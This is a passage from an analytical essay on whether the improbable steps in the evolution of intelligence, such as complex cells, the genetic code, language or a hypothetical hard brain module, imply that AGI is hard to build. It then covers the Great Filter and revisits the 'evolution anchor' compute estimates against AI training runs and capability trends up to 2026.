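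Prokopenko and colleagues regard recent findings of combined calls in birds and whales as consistent with their hypothesis, since many species may approach the threshold without crossing it. But we would expect the same findings if language evolved through many small, useful steps. A more distinctive prediction is that human languages should come close to the best possible balance between the speaker's effort and the listener's, while animal communication should not. Even if that proves true, it would show only that human language is different, not that it was hard to reach. Prokopenko and colleagues also accept that human history may make some features look more essential than they are.

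### A hard part that came before the visible change

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a complex-design step might have come before the rapid growth in intelligence rather than during it. The author conjectures that programs with general intelligence have high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. A program's complexity in this sense is the smallest sum of length in bits and the logarithm of running time among all programs that output it. If the complexity is 100, finding the program by trying all possible programs would take about 2^100 steps, or around 10^30. The author argues that the complexity of general intelligence is so high that evolution could have succeeded only by extraordinary luck, and that observers would find such luck in their own planet's history however rare it was.

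Such a step seems to belong between chimpanzees and humans, where the dates leave little room for one. The post avoids this problem by dividing intelligence into an easy module, E, which ordinary selection can keep improving, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity. At first, an early version of E worked with a crude substitute for H that was good enough for a narrow range of problems. Then H appeared by chance and replaced the substitute, and selection could quickly improve E to take advantage of it. The fossil record shows the rapid improvement of E, although the improbable event was the arrival of H.

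The post puts that arrival in "our chimp-like ancestor", which is still recent. Whether the dates fit depends on how long H had been possible before it appeared. If H depended on an ability that evolved only shortly before, the wait was short and the original problem remains. The author's best candidate for such an ability is hands, which evolved about 100 million years ago. The author considers that long enough relative to the roughly 600 million years before trees disappear. By the calculation used earlier, a planet with five hard steps in 5.5 billion years would complete one within 100 million years of its becoming possible about 9 per cent of the time, so a wait that short is unusual but far from impossible.

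H could also have arrived much earlier. A commenter on the post thought that chimpanzees already show too many human traits for the hard step to have come so late, and the author was unsure where to place it. If H arose in an ancestor of all monkeys and apes, the human brain could be a scaled-up primate brain and still depend on an improbable design. If it arose in the wormlike ancestor shared with octopuses, the model is the same as Shulman's third reading. An early date fits the evidence better but makes the model harder to test, because most of the animals available for comparison would have H.

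The argument for H comes from computer science, not biology, and has several gaps. The author agreed with one commenter that a problem can grow exponentially harder and still be manageable at the size needed for human intelligence. Another commenter objected that the measure concerns the shortest or quickest recipe for one particular program, when any sufficiently intelligent program would do. The author later described the treatment of observer selection as "unforgivably oversimplified". The model also requires a wide fitness valley between the crude substitute and H, since otherwise selection could have turned the substitute into H. Nobody has found a brain structure that looks like H or shown that such a valley exists.

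The two-module model still shows how the whole route to human intelligence could have been hard, even if the rise from ape to human intelligence was rapid and apparently easy. Selection may have been exploiting a design that had taken enormous luck to find. The table lists this possibility alongside the other steps.

| Step | Evidence that it was hard | Evidence that it was not | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
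| Neurons | May have evolved only once | Possible second origin in comb jellies; many parts already present in simpler organisms | Probably not hard; the kind is unclear if it was |
| Large, flexible brains | None that a shared ancestor or shared conditions would not explain | Separate evolution in octopuses, birds and mammals | Probably not a hard step |
| Enlarged human brain | Known in only one surviving lineage | Neuron counts fit other primates; single genes have large effects | Lucky mutations, but probably not a hard step |
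| Language | Known in only one surviving species | Many small improvements are more probable if each was useful | Disputed: chance event for Berwick and Chomsky, complex design for Prokopenko and colleagues |
| An earlier hard module | A conjecture from complexity theory | No known structure in the brain | Complex design, if it exists |

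## What each kind of step would tell engineers about AGI

Even if biologists worked out which transitions were hard, and why, engineers would still have to decide which ones matter for building AGI. The definitions of the two kinds suggest a simple rule. A chance-event step delayed evolution because it required a rare event. Engineers don't have to wait for accidents, so the step has no bearing on AGI. A complex-design step is a sign that AGI is hard, because it delayed evolution by requiring many parts to match, and an engineer's parts have to match too.

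This rule ignores whether a thinking machine needs the thing that evolution was slow to find. It also assumes that matching parts is about as difficult for a planner as for a blind search, which is often false. A step is direct evidence that AGI is hard to build only if three conditions hold together:

1. The step was hard, so that evolution would not have completed it on most planets.
2. AGI needs what the step produced, or something that does the same job.
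3. Engineers face the same obstacle that delayed evolution.

If each of the three conditions has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that the step counts against AGI is one in eight. If any condition fails, the step is irrelevant to how hard AGI is, and AGI may still be hard for other reasons.

The table applies the conditions to one example of each combination of kind of step and type of product. A product is cognitive if it is part of how a brain learns or thinks.

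| Example | Kind | Cognitive product? | Was it hard? | Does AGI need it? | Same obstacle for engineers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger behind complex cells | Chance event | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Genetic code | Complex design | No | Possibly | Only some kind of code, which computers have | No |
| Duplicated gene that enlarged the cortex | Chance event | Yes | Probably not | Something equivalent | No |
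| Hard-to-find learning architecture | Complex design | Yes | Yes, if it exists | Yes, if nothing else works | Yes, if foresight doesn't help |

### The merger and the genetic code

The merger that gave cells mitochondria may not have been a hard step, and even if it was a rare accident, it would matter little for AGI because machines don't need mitochondria. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection on Earth. Engineers also don't have to design a multicellular body before they can build an AI. Yudkowsky notes that complex cells and multicellular life plausibly took about a billion years each, yet engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. In his slides, Shulman concludes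 more generally that early hard steps seem less relevant to AI design.

The genetic code is a better test of the simple rule, because it may be the most improbable design in the history of life. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that it was hard to evolve because the code and the machinery that reads it depend on each other. Programmers routinely deal with the same mutual dependence in computers. A compiler translates a programming language into instructions a machine can carry out. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself, so the machine could not run it directly until something had translated it. They first ran it on an existing interpreter, a slower program that executes Lisp without translating it first, and had it translate its own text. After that, the compiler no longer needed the interpreter.

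People with foresight can put up temporary support and take it away later. They can also easily agree on a shared code if they can talk to each other. In 1963 an American committee published ASCII, which assigns a number to each letter and symbol, and computer makers gradually adopted it. So the genetic code could be a complex design that evolution finds on almost no planet, and still be no obstacle to AGI.

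### A larger brain and a better design

ARHGAP11B, a partial gene copy with one changed letter that appeared in the human lineage, is an accident that affected cognition. In *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022) tested its effect in organoids, clumps of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across, grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells. They counted basal progenitors, the dividing cells that matter most for enlarging the cortex. Two days after they added the gene to chimpanzee organoids, the share of new basal progenitors among the treated cells and their descendants had doubled. When they blocked the gene's protein in human organoids, the number of dividing basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

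They conclude that the gene played a major part in expanding the human cortex. The experiments measured progenitor cells in tiny pieces of tissue, mostly grown from one human and one chimpanzee cell line, so they can't show how much smaller a human brain would be without the gene.

Accidents of this type seem fairly common. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* concludes that the NOTCH2NL genes most likely multiplied separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. It counts at least five families of duplicated genes, found only in humans or apes, that researchers have linked to the growth of the human frontal cortex. Chimpanzees and gorillas did not evolve human-sized brains, so a duplication alone is not enough to produce one. But a lineage that keeps producing such duplications doesn't need billions of years to produce a useful one.

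AGI probably needs the equivalent of a large cortex, meaning a lot of processing capacity. But engineers don't have to wait for a copying error to get it. A programmer can change the number of units in an artificial neural network in seconds, and the limit is the cost of the chips and electricity to run them. So a step can contribute directly to intelligence without being evidence about how difficult AGI is.

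The last example is hypothetical. Suppose the brain depends on a particular learning architecture (the layout of its circuits and the rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons), and natural selection found it only by extraordinary luck because incomplete versions were useless. Shulman's slides allow for an unnoticed hard step of this type, an early nervous system that happened to scale up well. The LessWrong post's module H would be another. If no other architecture can produce general intelligence, and engineers can't reach this one by theory or by testing its parts, all three conditions hold and AGI is hard.

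Of the four examples, only the learning architecture can meet all the conditions, and only because its description assumes that the design isn't obvious to engineers. The architecture might instead be like the wheel, which is fairly obvious to a designer even though its halfway forms are useless to an animal. It would then still be a complex-design step with a cognitive product, but it would not make AGI hard.

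An accident can also meet the conditions in principle, as a merger would if it worked only between one unpredictable pair of microbes. If general intelligence began when a rare mutation connected two brain regions, and nothing hinted that the connection would be useful, an engineer would have to try pairs of components more or less at random. Engineers therefore need to know how much foresight would have helped with a step, as well as whether it was a chance event or a complex design.

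### Ten to the hundred tries

Yudkowsky argues that foresight helps enormously, and thinks it unlikely that human intelligence was easy for natural selection but will be hard for engineers. Natural selection is slow to adopt improvements and loses most of them. He compares it to a world in which every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had only a 4 per cent chance of catching on, and took a thousand generations when it did. He therefore expects every level of intelligence to be easier for engineers to reach than for natural selection, although evolution has a very long head start.

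The two graphs could still have different shapes. Yudkowsky imagines someone predicting that engineers will need eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, and then ninety more to reach the level of modern humans. This is possible if the last stretch is only slightly easier for engineers than it was for evolution, while everything before it is far easier. He would be astonished if it happened, because evolution covered the last stretch quickly and the human brain shares most of its architecture with the chimpanzee's. The one explanation he allows is that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by methods unlike those of a real brain, and those methods did not extend further. Since most AI systems are only loosely modelled on brains, this exception may be more important than he suggests.

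He extends the argument to hard steps. Suppose some step on the way to mice was so improbable that it cut the number of planets with mice by a factor of 10^50. He thinks a human engineer might still manage it easily. Even if natural selection needed 10^100 tries, he writes, "the problem still can't be that hard in an absolute sense", because evolution searches so poorly.

Earth can't have supplied nearly that many tries. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If each counts as one try, a step that needs 10^100 tries would succeed on fewer than one in 10^59 planets with life. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger than premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty, which covers only problems that were not hard for evolution. If he is right, whether human intelligence was a fluke makes little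 difference to how hard AGI is.

The claim can't be true of every problem, as the door with the keypad shows. Suppose the door now opens to a hundred-digit number, chosen at random. Picking out one such number takes about 332 yes-or-no choices, so it is equivalent to a 332-bit key of the type that protects encrypted data. A machine typing numbers at random would need about 10^100 tries, and the most that a brilliant person could do is avoid repeating a number, which halves the average. After *n* different tries, the chance of having opened the door is *n*/10^100 under any strategy. A computer that had made a billion billion tries a second since the Big Bang would have had a chance of about 4 in 10^65. (For an encryption key, a quantum computer could in theory reduce the work to about 10^50 steps, which is still hopeless.)

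Random typing therefore takes only twice as long here as an intelligent search. But if the digits followed a pattern a person could guess, such as the owner's telephone number, the person would soon get in, while random typing would take just as long as before. So the number of random tries a problem needs doesn't tell us whether people could solve it in a morning or would never solve it. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs the further premise that general intelligence has some structure engineers can exploit.

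Theory would have to supply a good deal of structure. If engineers could make 10^20 tries, theory would have to supply 80 of the hundred digits. If each try meant training and testing a large AI system, and they could make only a million, it would have to supply 94.

There are some reasons to think that cognition is not like a random key.

- Animal brains improved gradually. The separate evolution of large brains in octopuses, birds and mammals suggests that many intermediate forms were useful, though a key-like step could lie further back than their common ancestor.
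- Engineers can measure partial success. They can test a machine's memory, perception or use of language separately, and a system that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly is a better starting point than one that answers 10 per cent. But an approach can do well for a while and still be a dead end.
- Engineers search among computer programs rather than genomes. Working designs may be more common among programs, or easier to recognise. They may also be rarer, and nobody has a way of counting them.

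Many different designs could probably produce intelligence, whereas a lock has only one right number, but this difference alone doesn't help engineers. If natural selection needed 10^100 tries, it needed that many even with all the alternative designs within its reach.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that optimism about engineers needs its own evidence, from outside the evolutionary argument, and this warning therefore applies to Yudkowsky as well. Examples such as his wheel, or those on Shulman's slides, are a biased sample because they include only problems that engineers have solved. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at everyday temperatures and pressures, and chemists still can't do this nearly as well under the same conditions. Factories make ammonia at 400 to 500°C and a hundred atmospheres or more, which was good enough because farmers needed the ammonia, not the bacterial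 enzyme. Engineers may be able to work around the brain's design in the same way, but the ammonia industry is no evidence that they can.

Yudkowsky also says that if the problem turns out to be incredibly hard for mysterious reasons, researchers can fall back on reverse-engineering real mice. This is a strong reply to the lock example, because someone who could never guess a random key can easily copy one they are holding, and researchers have working brains to dissect. It is hard to know which features to copy, though, because a brain contains a great deal that has nothing to do with intelligence.

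### An ingredient nobody has identified

Accidents may be a bigger problem for engineers than the simple rule implies, because a step that happened by chance is simple to specify only if you know what happened. Suppose a lucky accident in an early animal gave its nerve cells some property that all later intelligence depends on, and no biologist has noticed that property. Engineers couldn't deliberately reproduce it, and would leave it out of their machines without realising.

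Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some "obscure genetic or physiological mechanism" in the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses may have been essential for the later evolution of intelligence and may have required extraordinary luck.

By the early nineteenth century the Royal Navy had almost eliminated scurvy by giving sailors lemon juice, although nobody had heard of vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed just as good because many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy. Lime juice contained much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on the navy's Arctic expedition of 1875. The navy could use lemon juice without knowing why it worked, but it needed to know why in order to choose a good substitute. An AI that copied a brain in full detail could likewise work without a theory of intelligence, but one built from simplified artificial neurons is a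 substitute, and it works only if the simplification has kept whatever intelligence depends on.

Research on the human cortex suggests that finding a missing ingredient can take a long time, even when researchers know what they are trying to explain. Geneticists finished the main work of sequencing the human genome in 2003, but biologists did not discover the effect of the gene ARHGAP11B until 2015. *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) describes the genetic changes that enabled the cortex to expand as still poorly understood, partly because duplicated DNA is particularly hard to study.

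Experiments can nevertheless identify an ingredient before anyone has a theory of it. Fischer and colleagues deleted both ARHGAP11B and ARHGAP11A, the older gene it was copied from, from human forebrain organoids, then restored one or the other. Basal radial glia, the type of progenitor thought to matter most for a large cortex, were scarcer without ARHGAP11B but not without ARHGAP11A. Removing parts and restoring them one at a time will eventually identify the ones that matter, if there are few enough to test.

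The method needs an organism that survives without the ingredient. Chimpanzees, for example, have working brains without ARHGAP11B. Biologists have no such comparison for the oldest steps, because every animal with a brain has mitochondria and all the intelligent ones descend from the same early nervous system. An ingredient that remains unidentified is therefore more likely to be an ancient one that all the compared animals share.

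Each mental task that a computer does well without the ingredient also reduces the number of abilities that could require it. If artificial networks without it eventually did everything people can do, the accident would be irrelevant to building AGI, however improbable it was.

Accidents would more directly affect engineers who might prefer to evolve an AI in a simulated world rather than design one. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if intelligence was hard to evolve, such a project might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets before it succeeded. If the hard step was a known accident, the programmers could write its result into the first generation instead of waiting for it to happen. They could not do this with an accident they didn't know about, or with a complex design that nobody could describe. Conditions on the early Earth may also have been unusually favourable in some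 way that a simulated world would not reproduce.

### Why a silent sky links the two kinds

Even an accident that engineers can ignore may affect how hard they should expect AGI to be, because it could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues that a civilisation able to travel between the stars would spread across its galaxy in a cosmologically short time and visibly change the stars and planets it used. None of the billion trillion stars in the observable universe appears to have produced such a civilisation. Hanson lists nine steps from a suitable star system to large-scale colonisation and infers that at least one is extremely improbable.

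A hard step in evolution could be an accident, such as the merger that produced complex cells, or the discovery of a workable design for a general intelligence. The second would be bad news for engineers if the design is hard for any searcher to find. An explanation of one type reduces the need for the other. When a car won't start, an empty tank and a flat battery both become more likely. If the tank turns out to be empty, the driver has no more reason to suspect the battery than on any other day.

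Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the route to humans included a hard accident, and a separate 30 per cent chance that it included a hard cognitive design step. They then conclude from the silence that it must have included at least one of them. The table shows how the probabilities change, first with the silence and then with a discovery that the accident was a hard step.

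| Possibility | At the start | Given the silence | Given the silence and the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Accident only | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Design step only | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| **Any design step** | **0.30** | **0.59** | **0.30** |

The silent sky raises the probability of a design step to 0.30/0.51, or 0.59, because it rules out the possibility that there was neither an accident nor a design step. Confirming the accident returns the probability to 0.30. Someone whom the silence had made more pessimistic about AGI should therefore find it more feasible after learning that complex cells arose by a rare accident, even though the merger that produced them has nothing to do with computers.

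The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The two steps are independent, so that one does not make the other more or less likely.
- Either step alone would be enough to leave the sky silent.
- Nothing else could have caused the silence.
- The design step would be hard for engineers too, and not only for natural selection.

The least plausible assumption is that nothing else could explain the silence. Civilisations may destroy themselves, have no wish to spread, or find interstellar travel impossible. If there is a 50 per cent chance that something like this would keep the sky silent by itself, the silence raises the probability of a design step only to 0.40, and confirming the accident brings it back to 0.30.

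One step may also be too weak to fully explain the silence. Suppose the accident alone would leave the sky silent half the time, the design step would always do so, and nothing else could. The silence then raises the probability of the design step to 0.74, and confirming the accident lowers it only to 0.46, because the accident would produce silence only half the time.

Conversely, if biologists showed that mergers between simple cells were easy, one possible explanation of the silence would disappear. The design step would then become certain in the original calculation, but only because that calculation leaves out other explanations. With the 50 per cent chance of some other explanation included, the probability of the design step would rise from 0.40 to 0.46. So for anyone who thinks the silence needs explaining, evidence that complex cells arose without extraordinary luck is slightly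 bad news about AGI.

Mills and colleagues report that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by their lack of success, since they have searched so little of the sky. Hanson's argument does not rely on signals, because he argues that colonisers would have reached the solar system or rebuilt the stars nearby, but it does assume that at least some civilisations want to expand. If Mills and colleagues are right that there may have been no hard steps, both starting probabilities of 30 per cent are too high, and whatever explains the silence probably happens after intelligence evolves.

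Followers of SIA also have reason to look for it there, since they favour hypotheses on which many observers like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom mention Katja Grace's (2010) argument that this would count against AI directly. A sufficiently capable AI should be able to overcome most barriers to space travel, so if intelligence is common and nobody has spread through space, perhaps such an AI can't be built. They think SIA arguably cancels this effect, because it also makes it very likely that we are living in a computer simulation, in which case the empty sky may not be real.

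Yudkowsky thinks any hard cognitive step probably came before mouse-level intelligence. He estimates that mouse-like ancestors took about fifty million years to evolve into humans, which is too short for a hard step to be likely. If the same step were hard for AI researchers, he suggests, they might build many different systems, some able to improve themselves considerably, that all got stuck at around the same point below a mouse's general intelligence. Whoever got past that point might then find the rest of the way easy. Shulman similarly concludes in his slides that mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI might give little warning of human-level AI.

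Yudkowsky had little confidence in this as practical advice because it rests on a long chain of reasoning. But he thought the prediction that very different AI systems would get stuck at the same level was arguably unique to the hard-steps model. In 2013, he saw no particular sign that AI had got stuck anywhere on the way to mouse-level intelligence.

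## Estimates of the computing power needed, and the record of AI so far

Yudkowsky's sign of a hidden hard step depends on where AI systems stop improving. Some forecasters instead use evolution to estimate how much computation AGI might take. They treat natural selection as a very long search that produced the human brain, and add up the computation that animals' nervous systems did along the way. If engineers can search at least as well as natural selection did, this total, called the evolution anchor, is a rough upper limit on the computation they will need.

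### How large the total is

Shulman and Bostrom made such a count in 2012, for engineers who wanted to rerun evolution on computers. They began with insects, about 10^19 of which are alive at any time. They generously assumed that each insect has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. That gives 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

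Simulating a neuron with a very simple model takes about 1,000 operations (such as additions or multiplications) for each second of the neuron's life, and a standard realistic model of its electrical signals takes 1.2 million. More detailed models can need 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that lump neurons together can need 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer would have to do between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. (The inputs they list seem to give about 10^34 at the lower end.) The fastest computer of the time could do 10^16. Computers were then improving by a factor of ten every 6.7 years, and at that rate a century of progress would only just reach the bottom of the range.

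They expected engineers to avoid much of this work, since a great deal of natural selection acts on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. But they could not say whether this would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The best-known version of the estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

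10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

The first figure is roughly the time since the first neurons, about a billion years ago. The last assumes that the average animal did about as much computing as a nematode worm. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are computing speeds for a one-year run. Multiplying these by the 30 million seconds in a year gives totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51, so Cotra's figure is towards the lower end of their range.

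The 10^41 figure was the highest of Cotra's six anchors, not her best guess. The anchors appear below as the research organisation Epoch AI summarises them. The figures are for training with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, learning from short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
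| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10 per cent was for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, checked the evolution anchor using the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, so the energy supply limits how much computation can have happened on Earth. After allowing for waste, Erdil arrived at about 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human brain and got 6 × 10^40, very close to Cotra's total. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods rely on the same uncertain conversion of brain activity into arithmetic.

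The total also leaves out the world in which the animals lived. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argued that anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate that too. The computing power this takes depends almost entirely on how detailed the world must be to produce intelligence, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that one computer powerful enough for the video game Minecraft would do about 5 × 10^27 operations in a billion years, which is negligible. One such computer for every animal would bring the total to 5 × 10^48, and a simulation of individual atoms could need 10^60.

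### Which luck to count

All these totals describe a planet on which evolution produced human-level intelligence. If only one in a million planets with simple animals gets that far, a programmer would need to rerun evolution about a million times to have a good chance of success. Dividing the anchor by that probability would raise it from 10^41 to 10^47. Erdil made this objection to the anchor in a LessWrong discussion.

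For anyone who rejects the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence puts no limit on how large this correction could be. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario, the evolution anchor gives no useful upper bound on the computing power needed for AGI.

The correction is smaller than it first appears, because the probability must cover only the part of evolution whose computation the anchor counts. The anchor starts with the first neurons, so it excludes the origin of life, the genetic code and complex cells, which a programmer would not simulate. The right probability is therefore the chance that a planet with simple nervous systems will produce human-level intelligence within another billion years or so.

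Suppose the merger behind complex cells happens on one living planet in 10^12, and one planet in 100 with simple nervous systems goes on to human-level intelligence. Dividing the anchor by the combined probability of both steps would raise it to 10^55, while dividing only by the probability of the step after the first neurons would raise it to 10^43. The second figure doesn't depend on how improbable the merger is.

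Some of the luck after the first neurons doesn't raise the estimate either, because programmers can write known accidents into the simulation by hand, such as the asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs or the changed DNA letter in the gene ARHGAP11B. The anchor therefore needs multiplying only for complex designs that nobody can describe and accidents that nobody has noticed, including any hidden in early neurons.

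Erdil suggested that the correction might be zero. If every ability that matters for general intelligence arose in the last 10 million years, there was too little time for a hard step, because hard steps tend to be widely spaced. The argument fails if something improbable happened earlier, such as the arrival of the hard module H or an unusually extensible early brain.

### Why one long run is cheaper than many restarts

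Even if there were hard cognitive steps, dividing the estimate by the probability of passing them would overstate the computing power needed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out in the same discussion that running many independent searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer.

While success remains unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* grows in proportion to *t*^*n*, as Shulman and Bostrom also noted. Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one step but quadruples the chance of completing two. One long run is therefore more likely to complete both steps than several short runs with the same total time, because it keeps the first step while the search for the second continues, whereas each restart loses the previous run's progress.

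Suppose there were two equally hard cognitive steps, with a joint chance of 1 in 10,000 over the billion years that the anchor covers. A programmer could restart the simulation 10,000 times, which would take 10^45 operations. Alternatively, one run could last 100 times longer. Its chance of success is about 100^2, or 10,000, times greater, and it takes only 10^43 operations. (The rule becomes less accurate as success becomes likely. The longer run would actually succeed about 41 per cent of the time, and it would have to be about 150 times longer to match the 63 per cent chance that 10,000 restarts give.)

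A more extreme example in the LessWrong discussion uses a rough estimate from Hanson's later work on "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space and visibly change it. The estimate is that one arises for every 10^20 planets, so the chance that a planet produces one in 10 billion years would be about 10^−20. Erdil assumed ten hard steps, so making the time 100 times longer multiplies the chance by 100^10, or 10^20. The whole correction to the anchor is therefore a factor of 100. The table shows how the correction depends on the number of steps, assuming they are equally hard.

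| Number of hard steps | Longer run needed if the chance is 10^−4 | Longer run needed if the chance is 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 10^20 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10^10 times |
| 3 | 22 times | 4.6 million times |
| 6 | 4.6 times | 2,200 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 100 times |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and that Erdil puts the correction at at most about six orders of magnitude.

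The 10^−20 chance covers the whole route from a bare planet, so most of the improbability may have nothing to do with minds. If ten equally hard steps make up the route, each has a chance of about 1 in 100, and two cognitive steps among them have a joint chance of 10^−4, as in the earlier example. Leaving out the other eight steps cuts the number of restarts from 10^20 to 10^4, but a single long run still has to be about 100 times longer. The length of a long run depends more on the difficulty of the hardest step than on the number of steps.

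The shortcut is weakest when one step is much harder than the others. Suppose the joint chance of 1 in 10,000 came from two steps, one with an average wait of 1,000 times the available period and the other with an average wait of five times that period. A run 100 times longer would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of success, because the harder step would usually still not have happened.

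The shortcut fails completely if evolution runs into Shulman and Bostrom's dead ends. If a planet started with the wrong type of nervous system, a longer run doesn't help. The programmer has to restart, and the full factor of 10,000 applies, though a programmer who recognised the dead end could stop the run early.

Recognising progress would help in other cases too. If the programmers could tell that the first of two steps had happened, they could save a copy of the simulation and start later runs from it, much as Lenski's group revived frozen bacteria. If each step had about a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a run, they would need roughly 100 runs to find the first step and 100 more to find the second.

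I expect luck in cognitive steps to add a few orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor if there were two or more such steps, and possibly a great many if there was only one. Shulman and Bostrom expected better search to reduce the computation needed by 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, which could easily outweigh that increase. We don't know either correction well enough to say whether the anchor should go up or down.

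### How far current AI is from the anchor

Developers train large neural networks, mostly on human-written text, rather than trying to rerun evolution, and they have used far less computation than the anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, puts the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10^23 operations. Google's PaLM model took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The largest published estimates by September 2025 were around 5 × 10^26. If training runs kept growing at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest would have reached about 2 × 10^27 a year later, almost 14 orders of magnitude below 10^41.

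Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so the comparison should allow for better methods. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a yearly improvement of about 30 per cent. Six years at the faster rate would make them roughly 700 times as efficient, so a run of 2 × 10^27 operations would be equivalent to around 10^30 operations with 2020 methods. That is more than the anchor for a single human upbringing, but less than every other anchor in the table, and 11 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

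The two improvements together multiply effective computation by about 10.7 each year, so a luck correction of 10^4 would add about four years to the time needed to reach the anchor, and a correction of 100 would add about two. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, the delays would be about seven years and three and a half years. But spending on computers can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, and the evolution anchor is so far away that growth would probably slow before anyone reached it.

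Developers have obtained considerable abilities with this computation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR has since lowered some of the recent figures by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, longer than its tasks can measure reliably. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI reported that its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, went from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

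AI reached this level with far fewer than 10^41 operations, so the evolution anchor was a valid but extremely loose upper bound for these abilities. Its size would matter again only if the current approach stalled and engineers had to search much more widely.

### Whether AI systems have got stuck

Yudkowsky imagined researchers who have had lizard-level AI for twenty years and still can't build mouse-level AI. He thought a hard step might plausibly lie between spiders and lizards.

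Nothing like this seems to have happened with language models. Models from several companies have improved together, and they have not all stalled at any one level on the tests above. Astral Codex Ten says there has been no paradigm shift since Cotra's report. The gains have come mainly from more computing power and more efficient use of it, although Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make her calculation obsolete.

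This is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems that differ greatly from each other. The leading language models have similar designs and learn from similar data, so they would probably get stuck at the same point for reasons unrelated to evolution. Second, modern AI is hard to place on a scale from lizard to human. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception in which AI gets far ahead of lizards in some respects but lacks one vital thing that mice have. A model that writes software well but is clumsy at tasks any mouse can do might fit that exception, and high test scores would not rule it out.

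People who think a cognitive design step is now unlikely can point out that AI already writes, programs and does mathematics, so any missing ingredient must be one that these don't require. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if the result is easy to check, and it predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. Easy checking lets developers reward partial success, like the keypad that clicks after each correct digit. A complex-design step would most likely lie where such rewards are scarce, so success at checkable tasks is weaker evidence of what AI can do on tasks that are hard to check.

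Models trained on human writing learn from the products of evolved minds, so their success does not test whether the design of such a mind can be found from scratch. It is still evidence about how hard AGI is to build, because engineers can use that writing.

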